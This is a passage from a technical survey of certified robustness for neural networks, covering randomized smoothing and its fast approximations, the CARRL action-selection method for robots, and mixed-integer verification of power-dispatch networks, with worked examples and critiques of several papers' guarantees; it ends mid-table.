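The certificate applies only to $g$. The original network $f$ may give a different answer on the same input, and it is as easy to attack as before. If a system certifies an input with 100,000 copies but then acts on a single forward pass through $f$, the certificate doesn't cover that decision. The system has to use $g$'s prediction, which requires a vote over noisy copies even when no certificate is computed.

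Such a vote can use fewer copies, because it only has to determine the winner. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues predicted with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds per image. The system abstained when the vote was too close to name a winner with 99.9% confidence. This happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000.

These rates are for ordinary images, and an attacker can raise them. A perturbation inside the certified radius leaves $A$ with the majority but can shrink that majority to barely more than half, which is too narrow for 100 copies to separate the two classes. If a vehicle hands control to a simpler controller whenever the classifier abstains, the attacker could force the handover at will.

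Voting also requires a limited list of possible answers. Seferis and colleagues extend randomized smoothing to vision-language models, which produce text from an image and a text prompt. If the model controls a service robot, its answers can be discrete actions such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", which are easy to count as votes. For free text, a second language model classifies each answer, for instance as "harmful" or "harmless". The noise and the guarantee apply only to the image.

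The judge makes mistakes, and they affect the count. If it puts an answer in the wrong one of two classes with probability $e$, a true share $p$ shows up as a share $q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

If $q>\tfrac12$ and $e<\tfrac12$, then $p$ is at least $q$. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the lower bound on $q$ is safe to use even when $e$ is unknown. But this requires the judge to err at the same rate on harmless and harmful answers. Suppose it recognizes every harmless answer but also labels 30% of harmful ones harmless. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 58% of them harmless, and the system could certify "harmless" when most answers are harmful.

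### Estimating the vote without holding it

Three papers from 2026 try to remove most of the copies. RRISE does the voting in advance, when there is no deadline. It runs 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the base network and stores the share of votes for each class. It then trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base network, and training changes only its last layer. In operation, one pass through the surrogate gives a predicted class and an estimate $q_A$ of that class's share.

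The estimate may be too high, so the method subtracts a safety margin. It takes a set of calibration images that the surrogate has not trained on, holds a real vote on each, and records by how much $q_A$ exceeds the lower confidence bound from the votes. The margin $\delta$ (here a number, not a perturbation) is large enough to cover these excesses on all but a chosen fraction of the images. Every later input gets the radius

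$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_A-\delta)$$

RRISE reports that this certifies nearly as many images as real voting with 10,000 copies. Certified accuracy, the share of images a method both classifies correctly and certifies, differed by at most 0.84 percentage points. That gap was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The method starts to save computation after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries, roughly the number of training images, because each training image needed a full vote. A controller making 50 decisions a second would reach 100,000 queries in about 33 minutes.

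The comparison with 10,000 copies somewhat overstates the surrogate's advantage, since adaptive sampling stops early on easy images. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 classes, two adaptive methods needed only about 2,400 and 2,800 copies per image, with no visible loss of certified accuracy. Compared with these methods, the surrogate breaks even after roughly 180,000 to 210,000 queries. For a real-time system, though, the deadline matters more than the break-even point, and the surrogate's single pass can meet deadlines that are too short for processing thousands of copies.

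A more serious problem is the failure level. The main comparison allows the lower bound on the vote share to be wrong for 25% of inputs. Stricter levels need a larger margin, and since $q_A$ can't exceed 1, the margin caps the radius that any input can get. The caps below follow from the margins that RRISE reports:

| Permitted failures | Margin $\delta$, CIFAR-10 | Largest possible radius | Margin $\delta$, CIFAR-100 | Largest possible radius | 10,000 real copies, all agreeing |
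|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | $2.05\,\sigma$ | 0.16 | $0.99\,\sigma$ | $3.64\,\sigma$ |
| 10% | 0.14 | $1.08\,\sigma$ | 0.44 | $0.15\,\sigma$ | $3.50\,\sigma$ |
| 5% | 0.22 | $0.77\,\sigma$ | 0.57 | none | $3.43\,\sigma$ |
| 1% | 0.40 | $0.25\,\sigma$ | 0.76 | none | $3.31\,\sigma$ |

At a failure level of 5% or below, no CIFAR-100 image can get a certificate. Yet RRISE reports a certified accuracy of 33.91% on CIFAR-100 at all four levels, even though $\delta$ goes from 0.16 to 0.76, so this figure cannot depend on $\delta$. The gap of 0.84 points therefore appears to describe the surrogate before applying the safety margin that provides the guarantee.

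*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) simulates the vote instead of learning it. The method runs the network once, calculates how fast its internal features change with each input, and treats the network as linear around the observed input. Gaussian noise passed through a linear function stays Gaussian, so a formula gives the mean and spread of the class scores. Another formula, the Laplace bridge, converts these into a Dirichlet distribution that approximates the distribution of class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 samples from this Dirichlet distribution and counts how often class $A$ has the highest probability. Each sample is one number per class, so drawing it takes far less computation than a forward pass.

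On data-centre graphics processors, this cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 seconds to 10.8, and the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7. The gain was larger on weak hardware that can't run many copies in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the time for one CIFAR-10 image fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

However, the confidence bound now accounts only for random error in drawing the simulated samples, not for the difference between the simulation and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the error of the Laplace bridge shrinks as the spread of the scores shrinks, but the certified radius includes no allowance for that error or for treating the network as linear.

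This can fail badly, as it does for the one-unit network. The network's slope is zero at the reading of 0, so a linear approximation predicts that noise has no effect and every copy is safe. With 100,000 simulated copies and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula would certify a radius of 0.38, about five times the true distance of 0.075.

The experiments point to the same problem. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, 100,000 real copies gave the correct class a certified majority on only 8.4% of images. At the same noise level, the simulated vote certified 85.4%, also for a network trained without noise. If both figures describe the same network, the real votes do not support about nine in ten of the simulated certificates. A sound method can't certify a majority that doesn't exist, yet Lin and colleagues present the higher figure as better robustness.

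### Accepting easy inputs after one extra copy

Most inputs to a working system are neither borderline nor under attack, so a full vote on each one wastes computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a proxy certificate, a quick test that approves clear cases. The system chooses a label by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and approves the label if the network's score for that label is above a threshold.

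To set the threshold, the designer collects 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs and runs the full smoothing certificate once on each. Only inputs that fail the full certificate can be falsely approved, so the designer picks the lowest threshold at which few enough of them pass the quick test. The aim is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though a perturbation has changed their label.

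On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14 and $\sigma=0.5$, the comparison came out as follows:

| Method | Inputs approved | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 on average |

The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29% of all inputs, or about 4% of the inputs that the proxy approved. (Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change get a certificate for every input from one pass, though with lower certified accuracy in this comparison.)

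The average of 829 passes is of little use to a system with a hard deadline, because the system must reserve time for about 2,000 passes at every decision in case the proxy rejects the input and the full certificate has to run. Used alone, the proxy always takes 51 passes. Another version takes both the label and the approval from one noisy copy, so it needs only one pass, but the label then depends on a single random draw.

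### An average over inputs, and an attacker who chooses them

Smoothing with real votes guarantees that, for each input, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. This holds even if an attacker chooses the input, because the system draws its noise afterwards. A second, independent vote on the same input would reduce the chance that both certificates are false to at most one in a million.

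A calibrated guarantee holds on average over inputs. A failure rate of 5% could mean that every input has a 5% chance of failure, or that one input in twenty fails every time. RRISE's surrogate fails in the second way because it is an ordinary network with no randomness in operation. If it overestimates the vote on an image, it will do so every time it processes that image.

An attacker can search for such images. The guarantee in RRISE does not cover images found this way, because it assumes that each new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. A gradient search could look for a small change that raises the surrogate's estimate $q_A$ without raising the real share of votes, and the proof does not limit the resulting gap between the two. RRISE lists a change in the distribution of inputs as a limitation.

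A second gap remains even when the clean input is ordinary. The certificate guarantees that the voted classifier $g$ gives the same answer throughout the ball, but the system no longer runs the vote. It returns the surrogate's answer, which may differ from $g$'s at a perturbed input.

The proxy certificate deals with part of this problem. Its calibration assumes that the clean input is typical, but then lets an attacker who knows the network's weights make any change within the radius. This works because the proxy's decision depends on fresh noise. Its chance of approving an input is therefore itself a smoothed quantity, and the theorem limits how much a small shift can change it. To keep false approvals at or below $\alpha$ after a shift of length $r$, the single-copy calibration has to hold them to

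$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

on clean inputs. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% for a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 calibration inputs, because the method always adds one imaginary failure as a precaution and one in 501 is already 0.2%. Accordingly, the paper reports no approvals at that radius for this version of the proxy.

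So the proxy's guarantee holds against an adversary who perturbs inputs, but not against one who chooses which clean inputs the system sees. Someone who finds a photograph that the proxy tends to approve wrongly can submit it repeatedly. The failure rate can also exceed 5% for a rare class or an unlucky set of calibration inputs. In one test with a vision transformer, it was 5.79%.

The average can mislead even without an attacker. The guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the whole range of conditions, but a vehicle's camera may record 50 nearly identical frames in one second. If the proxy handles low sun on a wet road badly, it may wrongly approve many such frames in a row, even though its average over all roads and weather stays below 5%.

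## Pedestrian avoidance: choosing the action with the best guaranteed outcome

A robot moving towards a pedestrian has to steer somewhere, whereas a classifier that cannot certify its answer may be able to abstain. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) introduced CARRL, a method that uses certified bounds to choose the robot's action. Everett and colleagues added further guarantees and experiments in a longer version, which a journal accepted in 2021. CARRL works with an already trained network and changes only how the robot picks an action from the network's outputs.

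### A score for each of 11 headings

The robot shares a simulated space with one other agent, which stands in for a pedestrian. The robot travels at 1 metre per second, and at each step it changes its heading by one of 11 angles, evenly spaced from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. Its network has two layers of 64 ReLUs and outputs a score for each heading. The inputs include the robot's goal and the other agent's position, velocity and size.

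The score, $Q$, estimates the total reward the robot will collect if it takes that heading now and acts well from then on. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with later rewards counting less than earlier ones. The network learned these scores by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Normally the robot takes the heading with the highest score for the observed input.

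Now suppose the other agent's measured position may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ along each axis. Verification tools for classifiers can check whether the top-scoring output could change within this perturbation set. This would give the robot a warning but wouldn't help it decide where to go. The warning also wouldn't reflect how serious a mistake could be. An image classifier's wrong answers usually count equally, but one wrong heading may lengthen the journey by a second while another causes a collision. Neighbouring headings differ by only six degrees, so their scores are probably close, and the robot could get a warning even when both are safe.

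CARRL instead calculates a certified lower bound $Q_l$ on every heading's score and takes the heading whose bound is highest:

$$a_{\text{CARRL}}=\arg\max_a\,Q_l(a),\qquad Q_l(a)\;\le\;\min_{s\in B}Q(s,a)$$

Here $B$ is the perturbation set and $s$ is a possible true input. Some invented numbers for three of the headings show the effect:

| Heading | Score at the observed position | Certified lower bound | Certified upper bound |
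|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Slightly left | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Hard left | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The unprotected robot goes straight. With CARRL it goes slightly left, because the score for that heading cannot fall below 0.60 wherever in the box the other agent really is. More generally, if any heading is certified to score above some level, CARRL will not pick a heading whose score could fall to that level or below.

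The robot's choice depends only on the order of the bounds, so it would still go the same way if all of them were 0.2 too low. If some bounds are looser than others, the robot may pick a heading whose true worst case is not the best available. The shortfall is at most the gap between the best heading's true worst case and its bound.

A simpler precaution is to enlarge the other agent's radius until it covers every position in the box. In the two situations that Everett and colleagues plotted, this gave lower scores than the certified bounds. The enlarged agent fills all the possible positions at once, but the real agent occupies only one.

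A variant of the rule also penalizes headings whose scores are sensitive to the error, by subtracting $\lambda$ times the gap between the upper and lower bounds from the lower bound. With $\lambda=1$, the penalized scores for the headings in the table are $-0.25$, 0.32 and 0.40, so the robot would turn hard left. With a very large $\lambda$, the robot ignores performance and chooses the heading with the smallest gap between its bounds.

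### From an undecided unit to a bound

The two-unit network from the first section is enough to derive the bound. It was

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

This time let the readings be $(0.7,\,0.5)$, each off by up to 0.2. Interval propagation puts $x_1+x_2$ in $[0.8,\,1.6]$ and $x_1-x_2$ in $[-0.2,\,0.6]$.

A ReLU whose whole range is positive is active and passes its input on unchanged, so $h_1=x_1+x_2$. If the whole range were negative, the unit would be inactive and output zero. The range of $h_2$ includes zero, so that unit is undecided, meaning it is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others.

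No single line describes a unit that bends inside its range, but two parallel lines can enclose it. For an undecided unit with input $z$ in $[l,\,u]$, they are

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

With $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.6$, the slope is $0.6/0.8=0.75$, and the lines become

$$0.75\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;0.75\,z+0.15$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(-0.2,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.6)$. The lower line passes through the origin and falls to $-0.15$ at the left end, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

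The sign of a unit's weight determines which line to use. Since $y$ contains $h_2$ with a minus sign, a lower bound on $y$ needs the upper line:

$$y\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\big[0.75\,(x_1-x_2)+0.15\big]=0.25\,x_1+1.75\,x_2-0.15$$

This inequality holds for every input in the box, and its right-hand side is linear, so we can find the minimum of that side without a search. The right-hand side equals 0.9 at the readings. An error in $x_1$ can lower it by at most $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, and an error in $x_2$ by at most $1.75\times0.2=0.35$, which leaves a certified lower bound of 0.5. The true minimum is 0.6, and interval propagation alone gives a lower bound of 0.2.

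A deeper network needs the same substitution several times. Start with the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. Replace each undecided unit by its upper or lower line, according to the sign of its weight. The result is a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, and the same step applies again. This procedure, back-substitution, ends with a linear function of the input:

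$$Q(s,a)\;\ge\;A\cdot s+\Gamma\qquad\text{for every } s\in B$$

The vector $A$ holds one slope per input, and $\Gamma$ collects the constants. Each heading has its own $A$ and $\Gamma$. If input $i$ can be off by $\varepsilon_i$, the minimum over the box around the observed input $s_{\text{obs}}$ is

$$Q_l(a)=A\cdot s_{\text{obs}}+\Gamma-\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,|A_i|$$

In the pedestrian simulation only two of the $\varepsilon_i$ differ from zero, so the sum has two terms.

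The formula extends to perturbation sets of other shapes. The $p$-norm of a vector $v$ is $\left(\sum_i|v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. If the errors, each divided by its $\varepsilon_i$, must have a $p$-norm of at most 1, the sum becomes the $q$-norm of the vector with entries $\varepsilon_iA_i$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm and gives the largest change in a weighted sum that this limit allows. A box corresponds to $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, and a disc or ellipse to $p=q=2$. For a disc of radius 0.2 in the example, the amount subtracted is $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.35^2}\approx0.354$ and the bound rises to about 0.546.

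Most of this procedure comes from Fast-Lin, an earlier algorithm for image classifiers that allows the same error in every input. Everett and colleagues adapted it to inputs with different units and used its bounds to choose actions.

If no unit is undecided, the bound is exact. Otherwise, the vertical gap between the two lines, $-ul/(u-l)$, makes the bound somewhat conservative. The gap is 0.15 in the example and doubles when the range doubles. A larger box therefore widens the gap at units already undecided and makes more units undecided. The effect builds up across layers because the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next.

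### How much the robot can lose

The same calculation with the lines exchanged gives a certified upper bound $Q_u$ on each score. Together, the two kinds of bound limit what the robot loses by not knowing the true input $s_0$. If $a^{**}$ is the heading with the highest score at $s_0$, then

$$0\;\le\;Q(s_0,a^{**})-Q(s_0,a_{\text{CARRL}})\;\le\;\max_a Q_u(a)-Q_l(a_{\text{CARRL}})$$

This is a certificate of sub-optimality. The right-hand side contains only bounds around the observed input, so the system can calculate it at every step without knowing $s_0$ or $a^{**}$. For the three headings in the table, it is $0.95-0.60=0.35$, so a robot with perfect sensors might choose a better action, but by no more than 0.35.

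The certificate does not rule out a collision. When every heading is dangerous, CARRL still takes the one with the highest lower bound, even though that bound may be very low.

### The price of a decision

On one desktop processor, a CARRL decision in the pedestrian simulation took 1.85 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.30 for a plain forward pass. In about the time of six serial forward passes, CARRL computes a bound that covers the whole box for all 11 headings. If we used that time to test six randomly perturbed copies of the input and none failed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 39%.

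But sampling works better here than that figure suggests, because only two inputs are uncertain and their errors often don't cancel. Testing a 10 by 10 grid of positions one at a time would take 30 milliseconds, and the grid would probably include a position close to the worst one. If the other agent's velocity were uncertain too, a grid with 10 values per input would need 10,000 copies and take 3 seconds, while computing the bound would take about as long as before.

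The time per decision also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.62 milliseconds, so the slowest decisions may take several times the average. In the 2019 version, a decision took about 20 milliseconds because the program bounded the 11 headings one after another. The later version bounds them in parallel.

The method was also quick on the cart-pole, where a decision took 0.68 milliseconds with bounds and 0.24 without, but that network has only two layers of four units. Everett and colleagues report that Fast-Lin can take up to 200 milliseconds to check a single image with a handwritten-digit classifier, and Lütjens and colleagues give tens of seconds for networks that classify small colour photographs. The timings for CARRL therefore establish real-time use only for small networks.

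### Rewards and collisions under attack

Everett and colleagues disturbed the readings with either random noise, drawn uniformly up to a limit, or a one-step gradient attack that pushes the network towards the action it scores lowest. The clearest results are from the cart-pole task, where the reward is the number of time steps the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to a maximum of 200.

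With exact readings, the plain network averaged 200. An attack that shifted each of the four readings by up to 0.075 cut the average to 105. For the pole's angle, 0.075 radians is 4.3 degrees, more than a third of the tilt that ends the run. CARRL with a half-width of 0.1 brought the average back to 200.

In the pedestrian simulation, collisions became more frequent as the attack or noise grew, and less frequent as CARRL's half-width grew. The average reward rose with the half-width up to about 0.1 metres and fell sharply beyond about 0.2 metres. The best half-width was close to the size of the attack, but it matched the limit on random noise less closely, probably because the attack always moves the reading to the edge of the box, whereas noise usually lands inside it.

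These gains did not always depend on a valid guarantee. In one example from Lütjens and colleagues, the measured position was off by up to 0.4 metres along each axis. The plain robot collided, while a robot using CARRL with a box of half-width 0.1 metres reached its goal, even though the box contained the true position only one time in 16. On the cart-pole, noise of up to 0.25 in each reading reduced the reward from 199 to 141. A box of half-width 0.05 raised it to 180, although the box contained the true state only about once in 625 steps. In both cases CARRL made the controller usefully cautious, but at most steps its guarantee did not cover the true input.

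The attack on the cart-pole is different, since a half-width of 0.1 does cover errors of 0.075. But the attacker there assumes the controller follows the plain rule. An attacker who knew about CARRL could instead look for readings that lead to bad actions under the new rule. The bound at each step would still be valid, but the average reward might be lower than 200.

Tighter bounds made little difference at small half-widths. Everett and colleagues replaced the two parallel lines with a linear program, which sets tighter limits on all the units at once but takes much longer to solve. Over 60 runs, the two methods chose the same heading at more than 99% of steps when the half-width was below 0.1 metres, but their choices diverged at larger half-widths. The agreement is partly expected, because both methods reduce to the plain rule when the half-width is zero. But CARRL's rewards were highest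 at roughly 0.1 metres, so the faster bound seems good enough in the range where the method works best.

CARRL also helped when another agent deliberately steered towards the robot, even though the robot knew that agent's exact position. Because CARRL allowed for an error in the position, the robot kept its distance and collided less often. The effect on reward was smaller than with faulty readings. No certificate covers this use, because the perturbation set describes measurement errors, not the other agent's next move.

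### Pong: trying every possible input

In the video game Pong, the network's input is four recent frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The attacker moves the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels so that the player's paddle sits too low and misses.

The ball's displacement is a whole number of pixels and at most seven, so there are only eight possible true images. The program redraws the ball at each possible height, runs the network on all eight images in parallel and records the lowest score for each action. Everett and colleagues needed no bound propagation here because these eight images are the complete perturbation set, which makes the lowest score the exact worst case.

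In sets of 50 games, the average result generally improved as the assumed displacement grew, peaked when the displacement roughly matched the attack, and then declined. A perturbation set that is too large therefore makes the player overcautious, even when the worst case is computed exactly.

The method is practical only because a single number, the height of the ball, describes the tampering. If an attacker could raise, lower or leave unchanged each pixel by one brightness step, there would be about $3^{28{,}224}$ images to try. Because the description includes only the ball's height, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who moves the ball sideways.

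### When caution becomes a failure

With a half-width of 2 metres, the simulated robot turned away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its readings were exact. This happened partly because many units become undecided in such a large box, which loosens the bounds.

The scores may also be wrong. CARRL assumes that training has produced the correct score for every input, but a large box contains situations that rarely came up in training. Running away can take the robot into even less familiar situations. Everett and colleagues consider a simple model in which every score is within $\alpha$ of the correct one. All the lower bounds then drop by $\alpha$, which leaves the robot's choice unchanged, and the certificate of sub-optimality grows by $2\alpha$. But nobody has a general way to prove a value of $\alpha$ for a trained network.

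Better bounds and correct scores would not remove the problem entirely. If the other agent could be almost anywhere, every heading might lead to a collision in the worst case, and a robot that plans for the worst case may stop or flee. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The remedy is a smaller perturbation set, which requires either better sensors or accepting that the guarantee will not cover some errors.

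### Tightening the bound with samples

The lines around an undecided unit depend on its range, so narrower ranges give tighter bounds. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate these ranges by sampling. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs many random inputs from the perturbation set through the network and records the lowest and highest value at each unit. It then uses these sampled ranges in the usual back-substitution.

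If a sampled range is too narrow, the lines may not enclose the ReLU and the bound may be false. PT-LiRPA therefore adds a margin at each end, based on the spacing of the most extreme samples, since a wide gap between the lowest two values suggests that even lower values are likely. The overall bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

For a small network whose true minimum is $-33$, interval propagation gives a lower bound of $-56$. CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin that lets the lower and upper lines have different slopes, gives $-42$. PT-LiRPA with 10,000 samples gives $-34.9$.

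Marzari and colleagues also looked for the largest half-width each method could certify on seven image classifiers. At 99% confidence, PT-LiRPA certified half-widths 1.6 to 3.62 times as large as CROWN's. Randomized smoothing certified a larger half-width on one of the seven, 0.0063 compared with 0.0047, but its guarantee covers only the vote.

The 99% figure relies on an assumption about rare values. In a network with 8,000 units, the method estimates both ends of each unit's range, or 16,000 values, so it can allow each estimate less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The experiments used 350,000 samples per estimate, too few to observe events that rare. The method therefore calculates the margin by extrapolating from the observed extremes with a standard formula from extreme value theory, much as RoMA, the sampling method for language models, extrapolates from a normal curve.

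The reported running time also looks too low. Marzari and colleagues give about 4 milliseconds per set of 350,000 samples for a classifier with five layers of 2,048 units. Those forward passes need roughly 13 trillion additions and multiplications, which would take about a third of a second at their graphics card's rated speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At either speed, PT-LiRPA is better suited to checks before deployment than to a robot that decides every few milliseconds.

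### From one decision to a whole run

A guarantee for each decision does not give a useful guarantee for the whole journey. The score $Q$ assumes that the robot acts well after the current step, which it may not do if its readings stay wrong. If the scores are exactly right and each certificate of sub-optimality is 0.05, the losses over 50 steps could add up to 2.5, which is twice the difference in reward between reaching the goal and colliding.

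One way to certify a whole run is to prove that no allowed perturbation changes any of its actions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this for Pong, allowing perturbations of up to one brightness step in every pixel. An ordinary network lost every point under such an attack. The researchers trained a new network with a penalty for actions that a perturbation could change, and used linear relaxation to bound that penalty. They could then certify every action in their test games, so no allowed perturbation could change the final score. The certificate covers only the starting conditions of those games, because a different start leads to different images.

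If some steps lack a certificate, the proof has to cover every path the run could take. With $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ uncertified steps, there are $m^n$ paths, so two possible actions at 50 steps give about $10^{15}$. The paper gives the count as $n^m$, which would be only 2,500 here. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, linear relaxation can bound how far a perturbation can shift the action, but bounding the reward also requires a model of how the world responds.

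*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, September 2026) bounds the total reward without following individual trajectories. The method builds on randomized smoothing. The controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before it acts, which makes the trajectory random. An attacker can then change only the probability of each trajectory.

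The size of that change has a limit. If the attacker shifts the first observation by a distance $\delta$, the probability of any set of courses changes by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.9 without an attack, and let $\sigma=0.05$. A shift of 0.05 can change probabilities by at most 0.38, so the average reward stays above 0.51. A shift of 0.2 can change them by up to 0.95, so the guaranteed average reward drops to zero. Li and colleagues reduce the search for the worst set of probabilities to an optimization problem with two unknowns. They solve it using rewards from simulated runs and subtract a margin for sampling error, so the bound holds with 99% confidence.

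The derivation assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that an early error affects everything after it, and they cite earlier work that reduces an attacker with a fixed total budget to one who uses it all at the start. But that budget covers the entire run, whereas CARRL allows the full error at every step. An attack of 0.075 on all four cart-pole readings for 200 steps has a total length of 2.1. With the noise used in the new method's cart-pole experiments ($\sigma=0.2$), this would be a shift of more than ten standard deviations, far beyond what the certificate covers.

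The method can also certify a measure of reward that penalizes risk. For a total reward $R$ and a negative number $\beta$, this measure is

$$\frac1\beta\,\ln \mathbb E\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

A controller that receives a reward of 0.8 in every run has a value of 0.8. One that receives a reward of 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest has the same average reward, but with $\beta=-0.6$ its value is only about 0.75.

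Training with this measure generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary average reward, and the gain was largest when the attacker had a large budget. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds. In a simulated moon landing, the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$ but fell at $-0.8$.

A simpler test problem, in which a controller decides when to service a machine that wears out, suggests why. A cautious controller services the machine well before it fails, so a slightly wrong reading of the machine's condition often leads to the same decision as a correct one. If the controller is too cautious, it services the machine so early that the extra maintenance costs more than the protection is worth.

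## Electricity dispatch: the worst case against the test set

CARRL must calculate its bounds within milliseconds at every step. A proof made before deployment has no such deadline, but it must cover every input the network may receive. Researchers have attempted such proofs for networks that decide how much electricity each power station should produce.

As demand changes, grid operators repeatedly look for the cheapest generator settings that meet it without overloading a line, exceeding a generator's limits or letting a voltage drift too far. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. Its full version, AC optimal power flow, is nonlinear and NP-hard. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that solving it from scratch for every new demand is so slow on large grids that operators often use a linear approximation instead. This approximation, DC optimal power flow, treats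 all voltages as fixed, and its settings may break limits on the real grid. A neural network can learn from solved examples and then produce settings in a single forward pass.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to calculate worst-case guarantees for such networks. They used the DC version of optimal power flow on grids of up to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The neural network's input is the demand at each bus, which can be anywhere from 60% to 100% of its maximum, and the bound has to cover this whole range. The network sets the output of every generator except one, the slack generator, which supplies the remaining power.

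### Turning the network into linear constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a ReLU exactly with four linear inequalities and one binary variable. Let the unit's input $z$ lie in $[l,\,u]$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, and let $h$ be its output. The variable $a$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive:

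$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

If $a=1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h=z$, and the first then requires $z\ge0$. If $a=0$, the first and third force $h=0$, and the second requires $z\le0$. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. If the range of $z$ doesn't include zero, the unit needs no binary variable.

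In the two-unit network with readings $(0.7,\,0.5)$ and errors of up to 0.2, only $h_2$ is undecided. With $a=0$, the output is $x_1+x_2$ on the part of the box where $x_1\le x_2$, and its minimum there is 1.0. With $a=1$, the output is $2x_2$ on the part where $x_1\ge x_2$, and its minimum there is 0.6. The true worst case is the smaller minimum, 0.6. If $a$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the upper limit on $h_2$ would become the upper line used for CARRL, and the bound would drop to 0.5 again.

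The rest of the DC problem is linear already, since the flow on every line is a fixed matrix multiplied by the power entering or leaving at each bus. To find the worst violation of a limit, the solver treats the demand $d$ as an unknown:

$$\max_{d,\,h,\,a}\ \nu\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0.6\,d_{\max}\le d\le d_{\max}\ \text{ and the constraints for every unit}$$

Here $\nu$ is the largest amount by which any generator exceeds its limits, and a second calculation does the same for lines. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each demand the solver tries gives a violation that can occur, so the largest one found is a lower bound on the worst case. Relaxing the binary variables gives an upper bound on the violation for any demand. When the two bounds are equal, the worst case is known exactly, and the solver has also found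 the demand that causes it. If time runs out earlier, the upper bound is still certified.

A whole domain is harder to search than a small box, because wider ranges leave more units undecided. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. The main search of a small box around one image took 0.08 seconds on average when they calculated each unit's range for that box, and 56 seconds when they calculated the ranges for all possible images. Venzke and colleagues kept the problem manageable by using small networks with three layers of 50 ReLUs and 80% of their weights set to zero. On a laptop, calculating the ranges took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst generator and line violations took another 1.4 minutes.

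One of their shortcuts weakens the guarantee. They treated a unit as permanently active or inactive if its state never changed across 100,000 sampled demands, which removed the binary variables for 56.5% of the units. But if one of these units changes state at a demand outside the sample, the solver models the network incorrectly there and may miss the true worst case. Tjeng and colleagues fix a unit's state only when its calculated range rules out a change, which is sound. The shortcut matters less for the comparison with testing, because anyone can run a reported worst demand through the network and see the violation.

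### What 100,000 samples missed

Venzke and colleagues bounded three quantities: the violation of generator and line limits, the distance between the predicted and optimal generator settings, and the extra cost. The last two require the optimal settings for a demand that is itself unknown, so the solver also needs the mathematical conditions that identify an optimum. One condition is that each limit is either reached or has no effect on the cost, and each of these choices adds another binary variable.

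The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, 19 generators, 186 lines and a maximum total demand of 4,242 megawatts (MW). The figures are averages over five networks trained in the same way:

| 118-bus grid | Average on test demands | Worst of 100,000 samples | Worst over all demands | Ratio of the two worst cases |
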